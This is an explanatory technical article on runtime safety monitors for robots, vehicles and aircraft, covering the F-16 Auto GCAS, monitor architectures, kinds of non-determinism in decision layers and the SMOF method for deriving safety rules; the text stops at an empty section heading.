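# Runtime safety monitoring for autonomous systems with non-deterministic decision-making

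## What is a runtime safety monitor?

A runtime safety monitor observes an autonomous system while it operates and intervenes when the system is heading for harm. Engineers fit monitors to robots, road vehicles, aircraft and software agents, usually because nobody can check in advance everything that the system's decision-making part might do. That part may have learned its behaviour from data, or it may choose at random or act differently when two messages arrive in a different order. The monitor is responsible only for safety and is normally much simpler than the rest of the system, which carries out the mission.

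In one well-documented example, a student pilot training in an F-16 over Arizona on 5 May 2016 turned so hard that he passed out. *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* (Hobbs, Mote and colleagues, 2021) puts the turn at nearly nine times the force of gravity and the speed at over 400 knots. The jet dived from above 17,000 feet to below 8,000 in less than ten seconds. A recorded voice in the cockpit called "altitude, altitude" and later "pull up", and the instructor, flying a second F-16, radioed "two recover" three times. At about the third call, the jet's Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System (Auto GCAS) took over the controls and recovered the aircraft less than 3,000 feet above the ground. The student remembered waking, seeing the ground come up fast and starting to pull up. By then the automatic manoeuvre had already begun, according to Thuloweit's Air Force account,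 *416th FLTS testers meet with Auto GCAS survivor*.

Auto GCAS has the three parts of every monitor: an observation, a rule and an intervention. It observes by continuously comparing the jet's predicted trajectory with a terrain profile built from onboard elevation data. Its rule, as Thuloweit describes it, is to act the instant the predicted trajectory touches the profile. Its intervention is to roll the jet abruptly upright and pull about 5 G until it is clear of the terrain, then return control to the pilot. Masson (2019), in *Safety Monitoring for Autonomous Systems*, a doctoral thesis from the French laboratory LAAS-CNRS, gives the general form of a rule as an observation followed by an action, and calls the complete set of rules a strategy. A weakness in any one part is enough to make the monitor fail. The terrain data may be wrong, the rule may trigger too late, or the pull-up may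 require more than the aircraft can deliver.

Auto GCAS overruled a human pilot rather than an autonomous system, but its rule refers only to the aircraft's trajectory and the terrain, so it would be the same if a planning program or a neural network were flying. Hobbs and colleagues treat this independence as a defining property of the safety mechanism. The mechanism does not depend on the inner workings of the primary controller, which is the capable but unverified component that normally decides what the system does. Engineers therefore need not repeat the safety proof each time somebody changes that controller. This is most of the appeal of monitors for non-deterministic decision-makers, which can behave in more than one way in what looks like the same situation. The proof does rely on a mathematical model of the vehicle, though, and Hobbs and colleagues are clear that it no longer holds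 if the real vehicle departs far enough from the model.

In the robotics literature, the same basic device is called a safety bag, safety manager, guardian agent or safety kernel. Engineers use "doer/checker" when they want to name the pair of components. "Runtime assurance" means an architecture in which a verified mechanism checks an unverified controller and can override it. A "shield" is a monitor, generated from a formal specification, that blocks or replaces unsafe discrete actions.

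### Where the monitor sits

The most widely used software architecture for autonomous systems has three layers, which Masson describes as follows. The decisional layer receives objectives from a human operator or another system and computes plans using an abstract model of the machine and its surroundings, but does not guarantee an answer within a fixed time. The executive layer converts each plan into a sequence of tasks. The functional layer carries out the tasks by reading sensors, computing trajectories and commanding the actuators. Its components exchange data, but none has an overall view. Each layer reports its results, and any errors it could not handle, to the layer above.

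In one of Masson's case studies, the French company Sterela was developing a wheeled robot to measure the brightness of the lights along airport runways. In such a robot, the decisional layer would work out a mission for runway 1. The executive layer would break that mission into driving to the runway, following one line of lights, turning round, following the other line and returning to base. The functional layer would keep the wheels beside the line.

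Engineers have put monitors in all three layers. In the functional layer, a monitor typically looks for a defective sensor or a component that has missed its deadline, much like an ordinary watchdog timer. Py and Ingrand (2004), whose work Masson reviews, replaced the executive layer with a monitor that could block erroneous requests from the planner and interrupt functions already running in the functional layer. In the decisional layer, a monitor can test a plan against safety constraints before the system carries it out. Lussier and colleagues (2007) dealt with faulty planners by running several planners of different design.

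All of these sit inside the control channel, the path that runs from sensing through decision to actuation. A monitor there can have access to the plan, refuse a single request while letting others through, or trigger a reconfiguration. But it is also exposed to the faults it is supposed to catch, since an error in the shared software or computer may disable it when it has to act.

An independent monitor is outside the channel and has its own means of observing and stopping the system. Tomatis and colleagues (2003) ran an autonomous tour-guide robot for five months with such a monitor on separate hardware. The monitor could observe and do little, but faults in the main software could not affect it. Masson regards the independent monitor as the last barrier, for use when every mechanism inside the channel has failed. It should therefore be simple, so that engineers can verify it to a standard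 they could never reach for the planner. Both kinds of monitor seem worth having in a machine that can injure people.

Independence comes in degrees, and designers lose it most easily through shared data. Woodman and colleagues (2012) built a robot monitor that could filter commands to the actuators or stop the machine, but it got its information about the world from the controller, so an error in that information could affect both. Auto GCAS may have a similar dependence. After a Taiwanese F-16V crashed into the sea in January 2026, much of the discussion in Taiwan focused on the air force not yet having fitted the system to its jets. In NOWnews' *F16V失事2／F-16保命「防撞地系統」是什麼？* (2026), a former F-16 instructor cautioned against that explanation, noting that Auto GCAS takes data from the aircraft's modular mission computer and would not work if that computer had failed. This is one expert's remark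 to a news site, not an engineering analysis, but judging any monitor's independence does require knowing which other components must work for it to function.

### Why the faults are still there

Runtime safety monitors are needed because engineers can't find and fix every fault before a system goes into service. Avizienis and colleagues (2004) group the means of making a system dependable into four categories, which Masson also uses. Fault prevention keeps faults out through disciplined engineering, such as the use of standard components and automatically generated code. Fault removal finds and corrects the faults that get in anyway. Fault forecasting estimates which faults remain and what they would cause. Monitors belong to the fourth category, fault tolerance, which delivers correct service despite faults by detecting errors and recovering from them.

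Fault removal is never complete for autonomous systems, for reasons that depend on the method. Model checking, in which a program explores every reachable state of a model to see whether some property always holds, is the most thorough method where it applies. But a model detailed enough to be faithful tends to have too many states to explore, and people make mistakes when they write models. Even if model checking left the decision layer free of faults, somebody could still get hurt. Fisher and colleagues (2013) used it to examine every decision that an autonomous system's decision mechanism could make, and could then guarantee that the system would never deliberately choose to move towards an unsafe situation. As Masson notes, an unsafe situation can still arise when the surroundings change in a way that no model included.

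Testing is also limited, because the number of possible situations is infinite, field trials are slow and sometimes dangerous, and simulation results are valid only to the extent that the simulation resembles the world. It is also hard to define a passing result for a system that can properly respond to the same input in several ways. The standards are strict, too. Commercial aviation calls a failure "extremely improbable" at a probability of about one in a billion flight hours, as Hobbs and colleagues explain, and a billion hours is roughly 114,000 years of continuous flying. Flight tests of Auto GCAS recorded 1,670 automatic fly-ups over 103 flights without a failure, according to Shapiro's Air Force feature *Point of Recovery*. Even this excellent record, treated as 1,670 independent trials, can only exclude, with 95% confidence, a failure rate above about one fly-up in 560.

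Verification is still useful alongside a runtime monitor. A proof about a robot's software always relies on assumptions about the hardware and the environment. Desai and colleagues (2017) used model checking for the software and a monitor to check, during operation, that those assumptions still held. Hobbs and colleagues warn against relying too heavily on the monitor. They intend runtime assurance to add confidence, not to replace the need for some confidence in the primary controller.

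### Reporting, editing events and holding limits

The F-16 had two safety devices that detected the dive. The voice warning was passive, which means it reported the danger but did not change what the aircraft did. It was correct but useless while the only person who could respond was unconscious. Auto GCAS was active, which means it could change what the aircraft did. Fault tolerance requires recovery as well as detection, so a passive monitor achieves it only when something else can act in time.

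Passive monitors still have advantages. The source code of an autonomous system may be unavailable, and inserting checks into it can disrupt its timing or invalidate an existing certificate, which is expensive to renew. Kane and colleagues (2015) avoided these problems on an autonomous research vehicle by building a monitor that only read the traffic on the vehicle's communication buses. A designer might well start with a passive monitor and connect it to the brakes later, after gaining some trust in its alarms.

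Active monitors come from two research communities. One of them, runtime verification, grew out of model checking and treats a system's run as a stream of events. An engineer writes a property in a formal logic or as an automaton, and a tool generates a monitor that reads the events and returns a verdict on whether the run so far satisfies the property. For the runway robot, one such property might be that no mission starts before the operator has loaded a map. The check can run during operation or afterwards on a stored log. A monitor that can also enforce the property inserts, deletes or delays events until the sequence is correct, for example by holding an early start command until the operator has loaded a map.

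Reactive monitoring comes from the engineering of safety-critical control systems. The monitor reads variables such as speed, distance or tilt and acts to keep each one within set limits, mostly through rules like "if the platform goes too fast, brake". Masson follows Bloem and colleagues (2015) in holding that event editing does not necessarily suit systems that react continuously to their surroundings. The physics supports this, because a moving robot's momentum carries it on even if the monitor holds back a command for half a second. The monitor therefore has to act while there is still room to slow down. The older event-based ideas fit software agents fairly well, since much of what these agents do consists of discrete requests that can wait.

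### Safe, warning and catastrophic states

To intervene before the system violates a safety invariant, a reactive monitor needs the system's possible states divided into three kinds. The invariant is a condition on observable variables that must always hold, such as speed below a maximum. Masson calls any state that violates it catastrophic and treats it as irreversible. The remaining states are either safe or warning states. The engineer defines the warning states so that every path from a safe state to a catastrophic one passes through one of them. When the system enters a warning state, the monitor intervenes to try to block every path to a catastrophic state.

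Suppose a robot must stay below 1.4 metres per second, can accelerate by at most 1 metre per second each second, and can take up to 0.2 seconds to engage its brakes after crossing a threshold. In those 0.2 seconds it can gain 0.2 metres per second, so the monitor must act at 1.2 or lower. Speeds below 1.2 are safe, speeds from 1.2 up to 1.4 are warning states, and speeds of 1.4 and above are catastrophic. The difference of 0.2 between the threshold and the limit is the safety margin, which is sufficient only if the actual acceleration and delay stay within the assumed worst case. If the robot is on a slope and gains speed twice as fast, it can reach 1.6 before the brakes engage.

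Treating a violation as irreversible is a modelling choice. A robot that briefly reaches 1.41 metres per second can slow down again, and probably nobody is hurt. Engineers treat any violation as final because a monitor that tolerated small violations would need another rule to distinguish them from large ones, and would have to apply it when the robot was already over the limit.

A monitor can miss a hazard or raise a false alarm. It misses a hazard when harm is coming and it acts too late or not at all. In July 2016, a security robot patrolling a shopping centre in Silicon Valley drove into a toddler who had fallen over, and Masson reports that the robot had been unable to detect him. Any monitor that relied on the same sensors would have missed him too. A false alarm is an alarm or intervention when no harm would have followed.

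The second definition is hard to apply because once a monitor intervenes, nobody can observe what would have happened without it. In December 2025, a Beechcraft lost cabin pressure over Colorado and its emergency system, Garmin's Autoland, activated by itself. According to *За първи път автопилот самостоятелно приземи самолет*, from the Bulgarian broadcaster BNT, the two pilots put on oxygen masks, chose to leave the system on, and let it land the aircraft near Denver. They were conscious and ready to take over, so they could quite possibly have landed safely by themselves. That same month, a Taiwanese F-16V without Auto GCAS fell from 20,000 feet to 6,000 with its pilot unconscious. NOWnews reports that he woke after repeated calls from his wingman and flew home. If the jet had carried Auto GCAS and it had activated just before he woke, the incident would have been recorded as a life saved.

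Published totals deserve some caution for this reason. Lockheed Martin's *Auto GCAS* credits the system with saving 13 pilots and 12 aircraft, while the Air Force Research Laboratory's *Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance* gives 12 pilots and 11 aircraft. The totals may differ because they date from different times. Both organisations helped to develop the system, and neither total separates the pilots who would have died from those who would have woken in time. Still, it is unlikely that most would have woken in time, given how late Auto GCAS acts.

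Auto GCAS acts late by design. A wider safety margin would miss fewer hazards but cause more false alarms, so its designers had to trade one against the other. Shapiro lists the system's three requirements in order of priority: do no harm, do not interfere, prevent collisions. This order makes sense in a fighter, because its pilots fly low and in close formation on purpose and can override the system. According to Thuloweit, the pilot's checklist before take-off includes checking that Auto GCAS is on. A pilot would have a reason to leave it off if it had interrupted a few good attack runs.

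## What does a non-deterministic decision layer change?

"Non-deterministic" can mean at least five things. Some are properties of the machine, and others are gaps in what the observer knows or has written down. They make different parts of safety engineering harder, but a well-built monitor can work without accounting for most of them.

### Five meanings of the word

Model non-determinism is a property of the description of a machine. An engineer modelling a warehouse robot may write that it can turn left or right at a junction without giving probabilities, perhaps because nobody knows them or because the safety proof has to cover both turns anyway. The real robot may turn left every time. Hobbs and colleagues suggest the same approach for vehicles that do not quite follow their equations, with the engineer replacing the single predicted next state with a range wide enough to include the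 real one.

Sampling deliberately adds randomness to a decision. A language model normally calculates a probability for every possible next token (a word or part of a word) and draws one. *Delta Debugging for Cyber-Physical Systems with Flaky Test Executions* (Valle, Ali and Arrieta, 2026) studies a lift dispatcher from the company Orona that assigns lifts to passengers with a genetic algorithm, which searches for good solutions by random variation. The simulated building is deterministic, so if the same passengers press the same buttons at the same times and get different lifts, the algorithm must be the cause.

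Run-to-run variation is unintended randomness. Apollo, Baidu's open-source driving system, has a planning module that always produces the same trajectory from the same input. Yet *DeFT* (Huai, Chen and colleagues, 2026) reports that in 20 runs of one simulated scenario, the car avoided a collision in only 16. When it failed, it pulled up beside a car waiting at a red light, turned left from a lane meant for going straight on, and cut the other car off. Apollo's modules run asynchronously, and the planner uses the most recent messages it has received, so a small delay elsewhere can change its input.

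Opacity is a separate issue, because an opaque network can be deterministic and still surprise anyone who has not run it on that exact input. In *Beyond Infraction Scores*, Bulat, Ardelean and Kirby (2026) put 14 roadside objects in a simulated car's way, one at a time. Each stuck out by the same half metre and left about eight metres free. TFv6, a learned driving agent, passed twelve of the objects cleanly in all 36 runs, including a trampoline and a dog house. It did not pass the other two, a vending machine and a plastic chair, in two of three runs each. The simulator varies between runs, so the network may not be the only source of this behaviour, but it is hard to see how an engineer could have predicted that the chair would stop the car.

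Retraining replaces the decision-making model but keeps its name and interface. Bulat and colleagues also tested X-Mobility, a navigation policy for warehouse robots. The released version stopped at blocked gaps in one of three sets of scenes. Two fine-tuned versions got through more gaps cleanly but no longer stopped at blocked ones in any set. *Stochastic CHAOS* (2026) points out that cloud providers can put a new version of a model behind the same name without telling the customers who rent it.

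### How far identical runs diverge

Run-to-run variation is probably the easiest of the five to underestimate. *Simulation Nondeterminism and Its Impact on Flaky Tests for Autonomous Driving Systems* (Osikowicz, McMinn and Shin) reports repeated runs of 220 short scenarios in CARLA, the standard open-source driving simulator. The result changed between runs in 43.6% of them, although the scenario and driving system stayed the same. "No collisions with other vehicles" was among the requirements most affected. In MetaDrive, a simpler simulator, results changed for only 3 scenarios in 1,000, but the two tests used different driving systems, so the simulators may not explain the whole difference. According to Valle and colleagues, an earlier study, *Evaluating the Impact of Flaky Simulators on Testing Autonomous Driving Systems* (Amini, Naseri and Nejati, 2023), found that up to 74% of tests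 were flaky in some configurations.

Fixing the random seed, the number from which a program generates its random choices, does not guarantee identical runs. Bulat and colleagues ran one scene in the CARLA driving simulator five times with the same seed and got two different driving scores, 53.7 and 32.2. Their runs matched exactly until a collision, when the physics engine began producing different results. Osikowicz and colleagues' CARLA runs already varied a great deal within the first ten seconds.

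Some of this is an artefact of simulation and would not occur on the road, but the part caused by timing would. *Analyzing the Impact of Simulation Fidelity on the Evaluation of Autonomous Driving* (2026) describes 30 runs of the same simulation that differed even with sensor noise switched off, and gives two causes. The software ran as asynchronous nodes in ROS 2, a common message-passing framework for robots, and the optimisation solver in the motion controller was non-deterministic. A real vehicle running the same software would have both.

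A language model can give different answers to the same prompt even under greedy decoding, in which it always takes the most probable token. Computers round after each addition, so the order of a sum can change the result. For example, (0.1 + 10²⁰) − 10²⁰ gives 0, while 0.1 + (10²⁰ − 10²⁰) gives 0.1. According to Thinking Machines Lab's *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, the order changes because a server processes several users' requests together, and the number of requests in the batch affects how it splits up the sums, so other users' traffic can change an answer. Yuan, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Give Me FP32 or Give Me Death?*, had attributed the reordering to the scheduling of parallel threads. Thinking Machines Lab rejects this explanation for ordinary inference, having repeated one matrix multiplication 1,000 times with identical results.

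The evidence favours the batch explanation. In *How Much Determinism Can Fine-Tuning Buy?*, Nagisettygari and Sindiramutty (2026) found no differences when they reran a small model on the same text by itself. When they ran the text in a batch of 32, the preferred token changed at 62 of 32,640 steps, or 0.19%. All 62 changes were in the 4.3% of steps where the two leading tokens were nearly tied.

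A single changed token can alter everything after it. According to a summary of *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* on OpenAI's developer forum, a standard server given the same prompt 1,000 times produced 80 different completions, but only one after Thinking Machines Lab made the order of the sums constant. Accuracy also varied when Yuan and colleagues ran greedy decoding under 12 combinations of graphics processor, processor count and batch size. One reasoning model's accuracy on a set of competition mathematics problems had a standard deviation of about nine percentage points, which fell to zero with 32-bit arithmetic.

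So engineers who control the server can remove most of this variation. LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* (2025) describes a deterministic mode for one serving engine, and Nagisettygari and Sindiramutty estimate that such methods cause about a twofold slowdown. A robot maker that runs the model on board can choose to accept that slowdown, but one that rents the model usually doesn't have the choice.

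### What each kind breaks

The table compares the five kinds across five jobs safety engineers have to do. A test oracle is whatever decides whether a test run passed.

| Kind | Replaying a failure | Writing a test oracle | Tracing causes | Bounding reaction time | Predicting the next action |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model non-determinism | No effect; the machine may repeat exactly | Oracle must accept every listed outcome | Analyst must follow every branch | Possible if the model includes a maximum delay | Gives a set of actions, without odds |
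| Sampling | Needs the seed as well as the input | Needs many runs and a pass rate | A failure may be an unlucky draw | Hard if output length or retries vary | Gives odds at best |
| Run-to-run variation | Needs exact inputs, timing and batch | One pass proves little | Failure may vanish by chance | Hardest case; delay depends on load | Usually right, wrong near ties |
| Opacity | Works | Easy to repeat, hard to generalise | No readable reason to find | Usually easy for a fixed-size network | Only by running the network |
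| Retraining | Needs the old version | Old expected results may be wrong | Old causes may not apply | Needs measuring again | Past behaviour is weak evidence |

Engineers can replay a failure despite run-to-run variation if they record what the planner's decisions depended on. Huai and colleagues logged the messages between Apollo's modules, worked out which ones the planner had used at each moment, and fed them back to the planner alone. They could then detect the same 658 collision failures every time. This works because Apollo's planner is deterministic once its input is fixed. With a planner that samples, they would also have needed to record the random draws. An incident recorder that stores only what the vehicle did is of little use for replaying either kind of planner.

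Non-determinism affects test oracles more. Osikowicz and colleagues note that testers can handle deliberate randomness by fixing seeds, allowing some tolerance or checking a probability, but that accidental randomness is difficult to control. The Apollo scenario passed 80% of the time, so three reruns would all pass about half the time (0.8³ = 0.51), and a tester could easily conclude that the fault was fixed. The verdict may also depend on the simulator. *Simulator Ensembles for Trustworthy Autonomous Driving Systems Testing* (2025) shows one lane-keeping controller on one road failing in two simulators and passing in a third.

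Non-determinism also makes it harder to find a cause by removing a suspected factor and checking whether the failure stops. If a failure occurs in one run in five, a single clean run after the removal is weak evidence, because 80% of runs would be clean anyway. Testers need 14 clean runs in a row before chance becomes an unlikely explanation at the usual 5% level. *Using Causal Inference to Test Systems with Hidden and Interacting Variables* (2025) therefore treats the effect of any CARLA setting as something testers can only study statistically, over many runs. Valle and colleagues automated the search for causes by cutting a failing test down piece by piece and comparing repeated runs at each stage. Their shortened tests often reproduced the failure more reliably than the originals, which suggests that much of the randomness came from events unrelated to the failure.

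Non-determinism also makes reaction time vary, which gets less attention than it should. In Yuan and colleagues' experiment, the length of the same model's answer to the same question varied with a standard deviation of about 9,000 tokens, or three minutes at an assumed 50 tokens a second. *ARIA* (2026) reports a milder version in a language-model agent that tests car infotainment systems. Three of six scenarios gave the same outcome in all five runs. In the others, completed runs did not contradict one another, and the main problem was that some runs hit a retry or step limit and produced no verdict. A monitor should never have to wait for an agent like this, because even one that reaches consistent conclusions may not reach them in time.

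### Why a monitor can do without determinism

A monitor escapes nearly all of these difficulties if its rule covers every command that the decision layer could give. The argument has four premises:

1. The monitor can observe the state that matters.
2. Its model of the machine's physics is right.
3. Some intervention can still keep the machine safe from that state.
4. The safety margin covers the worst that can happen before the intervention takes effect.

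If all four hold, and the engineer derived the rule for every possible command, then the rule holds for whichever command actually comes.

Suppose a robot drives towards a wall at 2 m/s. It can accelerate at up to 1 m/s² and brake at 2 m/s². The monitor checks the gap ten times a second, and the brakes take 0.2 seconds to engage. In the worst case, the decision layer commands full acceleration just after a check and continues until the brakes engage 0.3 seconds later. By then the robot has travelled 0.645 metres and is moving at 2.3 m/s. It needs another 2.3² ÷ (2 × 2) = 1.32 metres to stop, for a total of 1.97 metres. The monitor can therefore prevent a collision by braking whenever the gap is 1.97 metres or less at 2 m/s, provided that the robot starts farther away and the monitor applies the same calculation at other speeds.

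Like the Auto GCAS rule, this rule does not depend on the decision layer, because the calculation uses the most harmful command available and no probabilities. Its premises are more doubtful than its logic.

Observation is likely to fail first. If the range sensor overestimates the distance by 0.3 metres, the robot can still be moving at about 1.1 metres per second when it reaches the wall. The problem is worse if a neural network estimates the gap from camera images, because the safety argument then relies on an unpredictable component for the measurement, even though it avoids relying on one for the decision.

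Something as ordinary as a wet floor can make the physical model fail. If the brakes deliver only 1.5 metres per second each second, the robot hits the wall at 1.15 metres per second. Model non-determinism is useful here, because the engineer can specify braking of "anywhere from 1.5 to 2", calculate with the lower figure, and have the monitor act at 2.41 metres. This makes the monitor less permissive, because the robot now also stops early on dry floors.

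Hobbs and colleagues give the example of a car travelling at 100 miles per hour, two feet from a wall. The car still satisfies its safety constraint because it has not hit anything, but no intervention can prevent the crash, since even braking hard at 8 m/s² it would need about 125 metres to stop. A monitor therefore has to keep the machine within the safe set, the states from which it can still avoid violating its safety constraints.

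The margin makes the proof depend on run-to-run variation again, because timing can vary in the monitor as well as in the decision layer. If the monitor shares a busy computer and the 0.3-second delay sometimes becomes 0.5 seconds, the robot needs 2.69 metres. The proof has to use the longest delay, not the average. This is another reason to give the monitor its own hardware.

The argument also tacitly assumes that somebody knows what the worst command is. For the robot, this is known because the motor limits how fast it can accelerate. A software agent that can write and run any program has no comparable limit, so its designers have to restrict it to a set of actions that somebody can analyse before the argument applies. Even a perfect guarantee covers only the safety invariant, so a robot whose decision layer keeps heading for the wall will stay safe but get nothing done.

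A monitor loses the protection when its checks depend on the decision layer, for example by predicting that layer's choices. A monitor based on what Apollo usually does in the scenario above would have missed every collision. A monitor that predicts motion under the worst command does not have this weakness.

Another way is to imitate the decision layer, for example by running a second copy and raising an alarm when the two disagree, but healthy copies can disagree too. At Nagisettygari and Sindiramutty's rate of 0.19%, a system making ten decisions a second would produce about 68 false alarms an hour. Their figure comes from a small language model choosing tokens, so a vehicle's rate could be very different, but this design needs either repeatable arithmetic or some tolerance for harmless disagreement.

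A monitor can also judge the decision layer, typically with a learned model of its normal outputs. Retraining the decision layer may change which outputs are normal, and therefore what the monitor covers. Judging, imitating and predicting monitors are still worth building, because they may warn earlier or catch errors that nobody can write a physical rule for. But engineers have to support them with statistics and collect those statistics again when the decision layer changes, whereas the wall rule needs a new proof only when the robot or its surroundings change.

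### Rare errors at ten decisions a second

Statistics look less reassuring once a system makes decisions quickly. Suppose a decision layer makes an unsafe choice once in 10,000 decisions and decides ten times a second. An hour contains 36,000 decisions, so the expected number of unsafe choices is 36,000 ÷ 10,000 = 3.6. If the choices are independent, the chance of at least one is

1 − (1 − 0.0001)³⁶⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 1 − e^(−3.6) ≈ 0.97.

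The first unsafe choice would more likely than not come within 12 minutes. To bring the chance of an unsafe choice down to 1% per hour, the decision layer could make only about one unsafe choice in 3.6 million. Meeting the aviation standard of one in a billion per hour would require about one in 36 trillion.

Independence is a poor assumption, though. Correlation leaves the expected number at 3.6 but can greatly change the 97%. If unsafe choices come in unbroken runs of 36, a run occurs once every ten hours on average, and the chance of meeting one in a given hour is about 10%. The chance falls to 0.01% in the extreme case where every decision in an hour is unsafe or none is, and rises to 100% if the errors are spread so evenly that every hour contains three or four.

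Real errors seem to cluster by situation. Bulat and colleagues sent learned driving agents towards two parked cars that left too little room to pass. TFv6 and TF++ stopped in all 12 of their runs each, while BridgeDrive and SimLingo did not stop in any. BridgeDrive's failure depended on the blocked road and very little on chance, so a fleet of cars running it would presumably all fail at the same spot. The changed tokens in Nagisettygari and Sindiramutty's experiment also clustered, occurring at 4.4% of the near-ties and at no other steps. An average error rate therefore depends heavily on which situations the testers included. A site with twice as many blocked corridors could have twice the errors.

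When unsafe commands cluster, fewer hours contain any, but each episode is more dangerous. One unsafe command lasts a tenth of a second and adds at most 0.1 metres per second to the robot's speed. A run of 36 lasts 3.6 seconds, long enough for a robot that starts at 2 metres per second to cover nearly 14 metres. Clustering also makes a brief intervention less useful. If the monitor brakes for one second and then hands back control, the decision layer is still in the situation it got wrong.

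## How are safety rules derived from hazards?

The rule for the robot and the wall was easy to write because the hazard was obvious. Engineers designing a monitor for a real machine start without a list of hazards. They must turn a description such as "this robot will drive along runways at night" into rules that a simple computer can follow. They also want some assurance that the rules prevent harm, leave the robot able to work and don't contradict one another.

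LAAS-CNRS developed a method for deriving safety rules from hazards, called the Safety Monitoring Framework, or SMOF. Machin and colleagues presented it in 2018 in *SMOF*, noting that researchers had hardly explored how to specify a monitor's rules. Masson applied it to the Sterela robot and extended it. Engineers first analyse the hazards and restate those that a monitor could prevent as safety invariants. They model each invariant together with what the monitor can observe and do, and a program searches the model for rules that work. Finally, they check the rules for different invariants against one another. All of this happens before the robot goes into service, so the monitor on board only has to compare a few measurements with thresholds and act.

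### Finding the hazards

Chemical engineers developed hazard and operability analysis (HAZOP), in which a team applies guide words such as "no", "later" and "other than" to each part of a description of normal operation. HAZOP-UML applies the guide words to diagrams in the Unified Modeling Language (UML), a standard notation for software designs. One type of diagram shows, in order, the messages between the operator and the robot during a mission.

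The operator's first message to the Sterela robot loads a map of the airfield. Applying "other than" to this message produces a deviation in which the operator loads the wrong map. The robot would then plan its route from that map and might drive through a prohibited zone. The analysts rated the severity as high and recommended marking the zones so that the robot could detect them even with the wrong map, and monitoring its distance from them. When "other than" is applied to the message that sends the robot to runway 1, the robot measures lights on a runway where aircraft are landing. The analysts relied on people to prevent this, requiring the control tower to validate the mission and the operator to confirm that the robot is on the right runway.

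Guide words about time can uncover hazards that a list of broken parts would miss. *Safety MOnitoring Framework (SMOF)* (Masson, Machin and colleagues, 2016) gives the example of a factory robot that holds out its gripper to a worker. If the robot does this later than expected, the worker may have stopped paying attention, and the gripper may hit him. This can happen while every part of the robot is working properly, because the hazard comes only from the timing, which a non-deterministic decision layer can easily vary.

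The model of the Sterela robot had five use cases, with a total of 47 messages and 24 conditions. Combining these with the guide words produced 1,623 deviations. The analysts interpreted only 226 of them, presumably because many pairings of a guide word and a message make no practical sense. They gave 97 a severity above zero and condensed those into ten hazards. Sterela had to extend its own requirements software to generate part of the tables, because filling in 1,623 rows by hand would be error-prone.

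### Which hazards a monitor can prevent

The monitor could handle only four of the ten hazards: dangerous speed, being unable to clear the runway, entering an unauthorised zone and colliding with an obstacle. Operating rules for people covered five others: a runway open to planes, an insufficient battery charge, incorrectly checked lights, an unavailable operator, and the robot falling while somebody loads or unloads it. The tenth, debris left on the runway, led to a requirement on the robot's mechanical structure. The proportion was similar for a mobile arm from the German company KUKA, for which Masson reports that a monitor could handle 7 of 13 invariants.

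Even the four needed some reinterpretation. If an aircraft has to make an emergency landing, the robot must get off the runway quickly, and the designers first planned for it to drive itself away. They dropped this plan after the analysis because somebody would have had to certify the navigation, sensors, actuators and battery, and because the robot cannot measure its remaining charge precisely enough to rule out stopping halfway. In the revised plan, the operator fetches the robot, on the assumption that there is time. The operator works at a distance in the dark, so the robot must report its position reliably. The invariant therefore became "the robot must not move if the communication is not operational", and the rule is that the robot comes to a full stop as soon as the link fails.

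A monitor could follow this rule perfectly and the hazard, a blocked runway, would still occur if the operator were slow. Masson acknowledges that no method exists for turning a hazard into an invariant and that the step relies on expertise. This is probably the weakest step in the process, because all the formal proof comes after it.

### Modelling an invariant

The model describes the system as the monitor observes it. For a speed limit, it has the three classes of speed described earlier: below the margin, within it, and at or above the limit. The model initially allows transitions between any two classes. The engineer then removes those that are physically impossible, such as a jump from below the margin to at or above the limit.

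The model does not include the decision layer. It is deliberately non-deterministic, so the robot in the model can do anything that the engineer has not ruled out as physically impossible.

An intervention has an effect and, usually, preconditions. The effect removes transitions; braking, for example, removes those that lead to a higher speed class. A static precondition concerns the present state. For example, a lock that stops an arm from extending works only if the arm is still folded. A sequential precondition concerns the state just before. Braking works only if the speed was below the margin one step earlier, because the engineer calculated the margin on the assumption that braking starts at the threshold. A robot that has been within the margin for some time may be too close to the limit to brake in time.

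### How wide the margin has to be

Suppose the Sterela robot approaches a prohibited zone at 1.4 metres per second, the top speed at which it measures lights. As illustrative values, let the monitor and brakes take 0.3 seconds to react and let the robot then slow by 1 metre per second each second. The distance it needs is

1.4 × 0.3 + 1.4² ÷ (2 × 1) = 0.42 + 0.98 = 1.40 metres.

The warning states must therefore begin at least 1.40 metres from the zone. If the robot's position estimate can be wrong by half a metre, they must begin at least 1.90 metres away.

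Unlike the wall calculation, this one leaves out acceleration during the reaction time, because it relies on a separate rule to limit speed. If that rule failed and the robot arrived at 1.6 metres per second, it would need 1.76 metres to stop and would end up 36 centimetres inside the zone. The distance rule therefore depends on the speed rule, although the engineers model the two separately.

The margin for obstacles has to be larger because people move. Masson assumes a pedestrian walking at 5 kilometres per hour. With the same illustrative values, the robot takes 1.7 seconds to stop. Someone walking towards it covers 2.36 metres in that time, so the monitor must act when the person is 3.76 metres away. Vehicles don't enter the calculation because an operating rule bans them from the runway while the robot is working. A service van doing 30 kilometres per hour would raise the figure to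 about 15.6 metres, so the monitor depends on people following a rule it cannot enforce.

### Safety and permissiveness in temporal logic

A monitor that kept the brakes on permanently would satisfy all these invariants. SMOF therefore requires a strategy to be both safe and permissive, and expresses both properties in computation tree logic (CTL), which describes the branching tree of a system's possible futures. Each CTL operator has two letters. The first is A ("on every branch") or E ("on at least one branch"), and the second is G ("at every moment"), F ("at some moment") or X ("at the next moment").

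A system is safe if it is never in a catastrophic state in any possible future. This is written AG ¬cata, where AG means "always, in every possible future", ¬ means "not", and "cata" stands for the catastrophic states.

Universal permissiveness is AG(EF s) for every non-catastrophic state s, which means the system can reach s from every reachable state. Simple permissiveness is EF s, which requires only that the system can reach s from the initial state.

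For the prohibited zone, the only available intervention is a full stop. Once the monitor stops the robot near the zone, the robot can no longer reach the states far from the zone. The strategy is safe, and it satisfies EF s because the robot could reach all these states before the stop, but it fails AG(EF s). A person then has to move the robot and restart it. Masson accepts this because a robot that has come so close to a forbidden area probably has a fault in its control channel.

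Both forms of permissiveness concern only what is possible. EF s guarantees that the monitor leaves a route to s open, but a poor planner may never take it.

To find a strategy, a program assigns interventions to the warning states, and the model checker NuSMV tests whether the result is safe and permissive. With two interventions, each warning state has four options (neither, one, the other or both), so three warning states give 4³ = 64 possible strategies. The program builds these as a tree and abandons unpromising branches early. LAAS-CNRS developed the program because writing and checking the rules by hand in NuSMV can be tedious and error-prone. Shields are also synthesized automatically, but SMOF produces a short table of conditions and responses.

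### A strategy that is safe but not permissive

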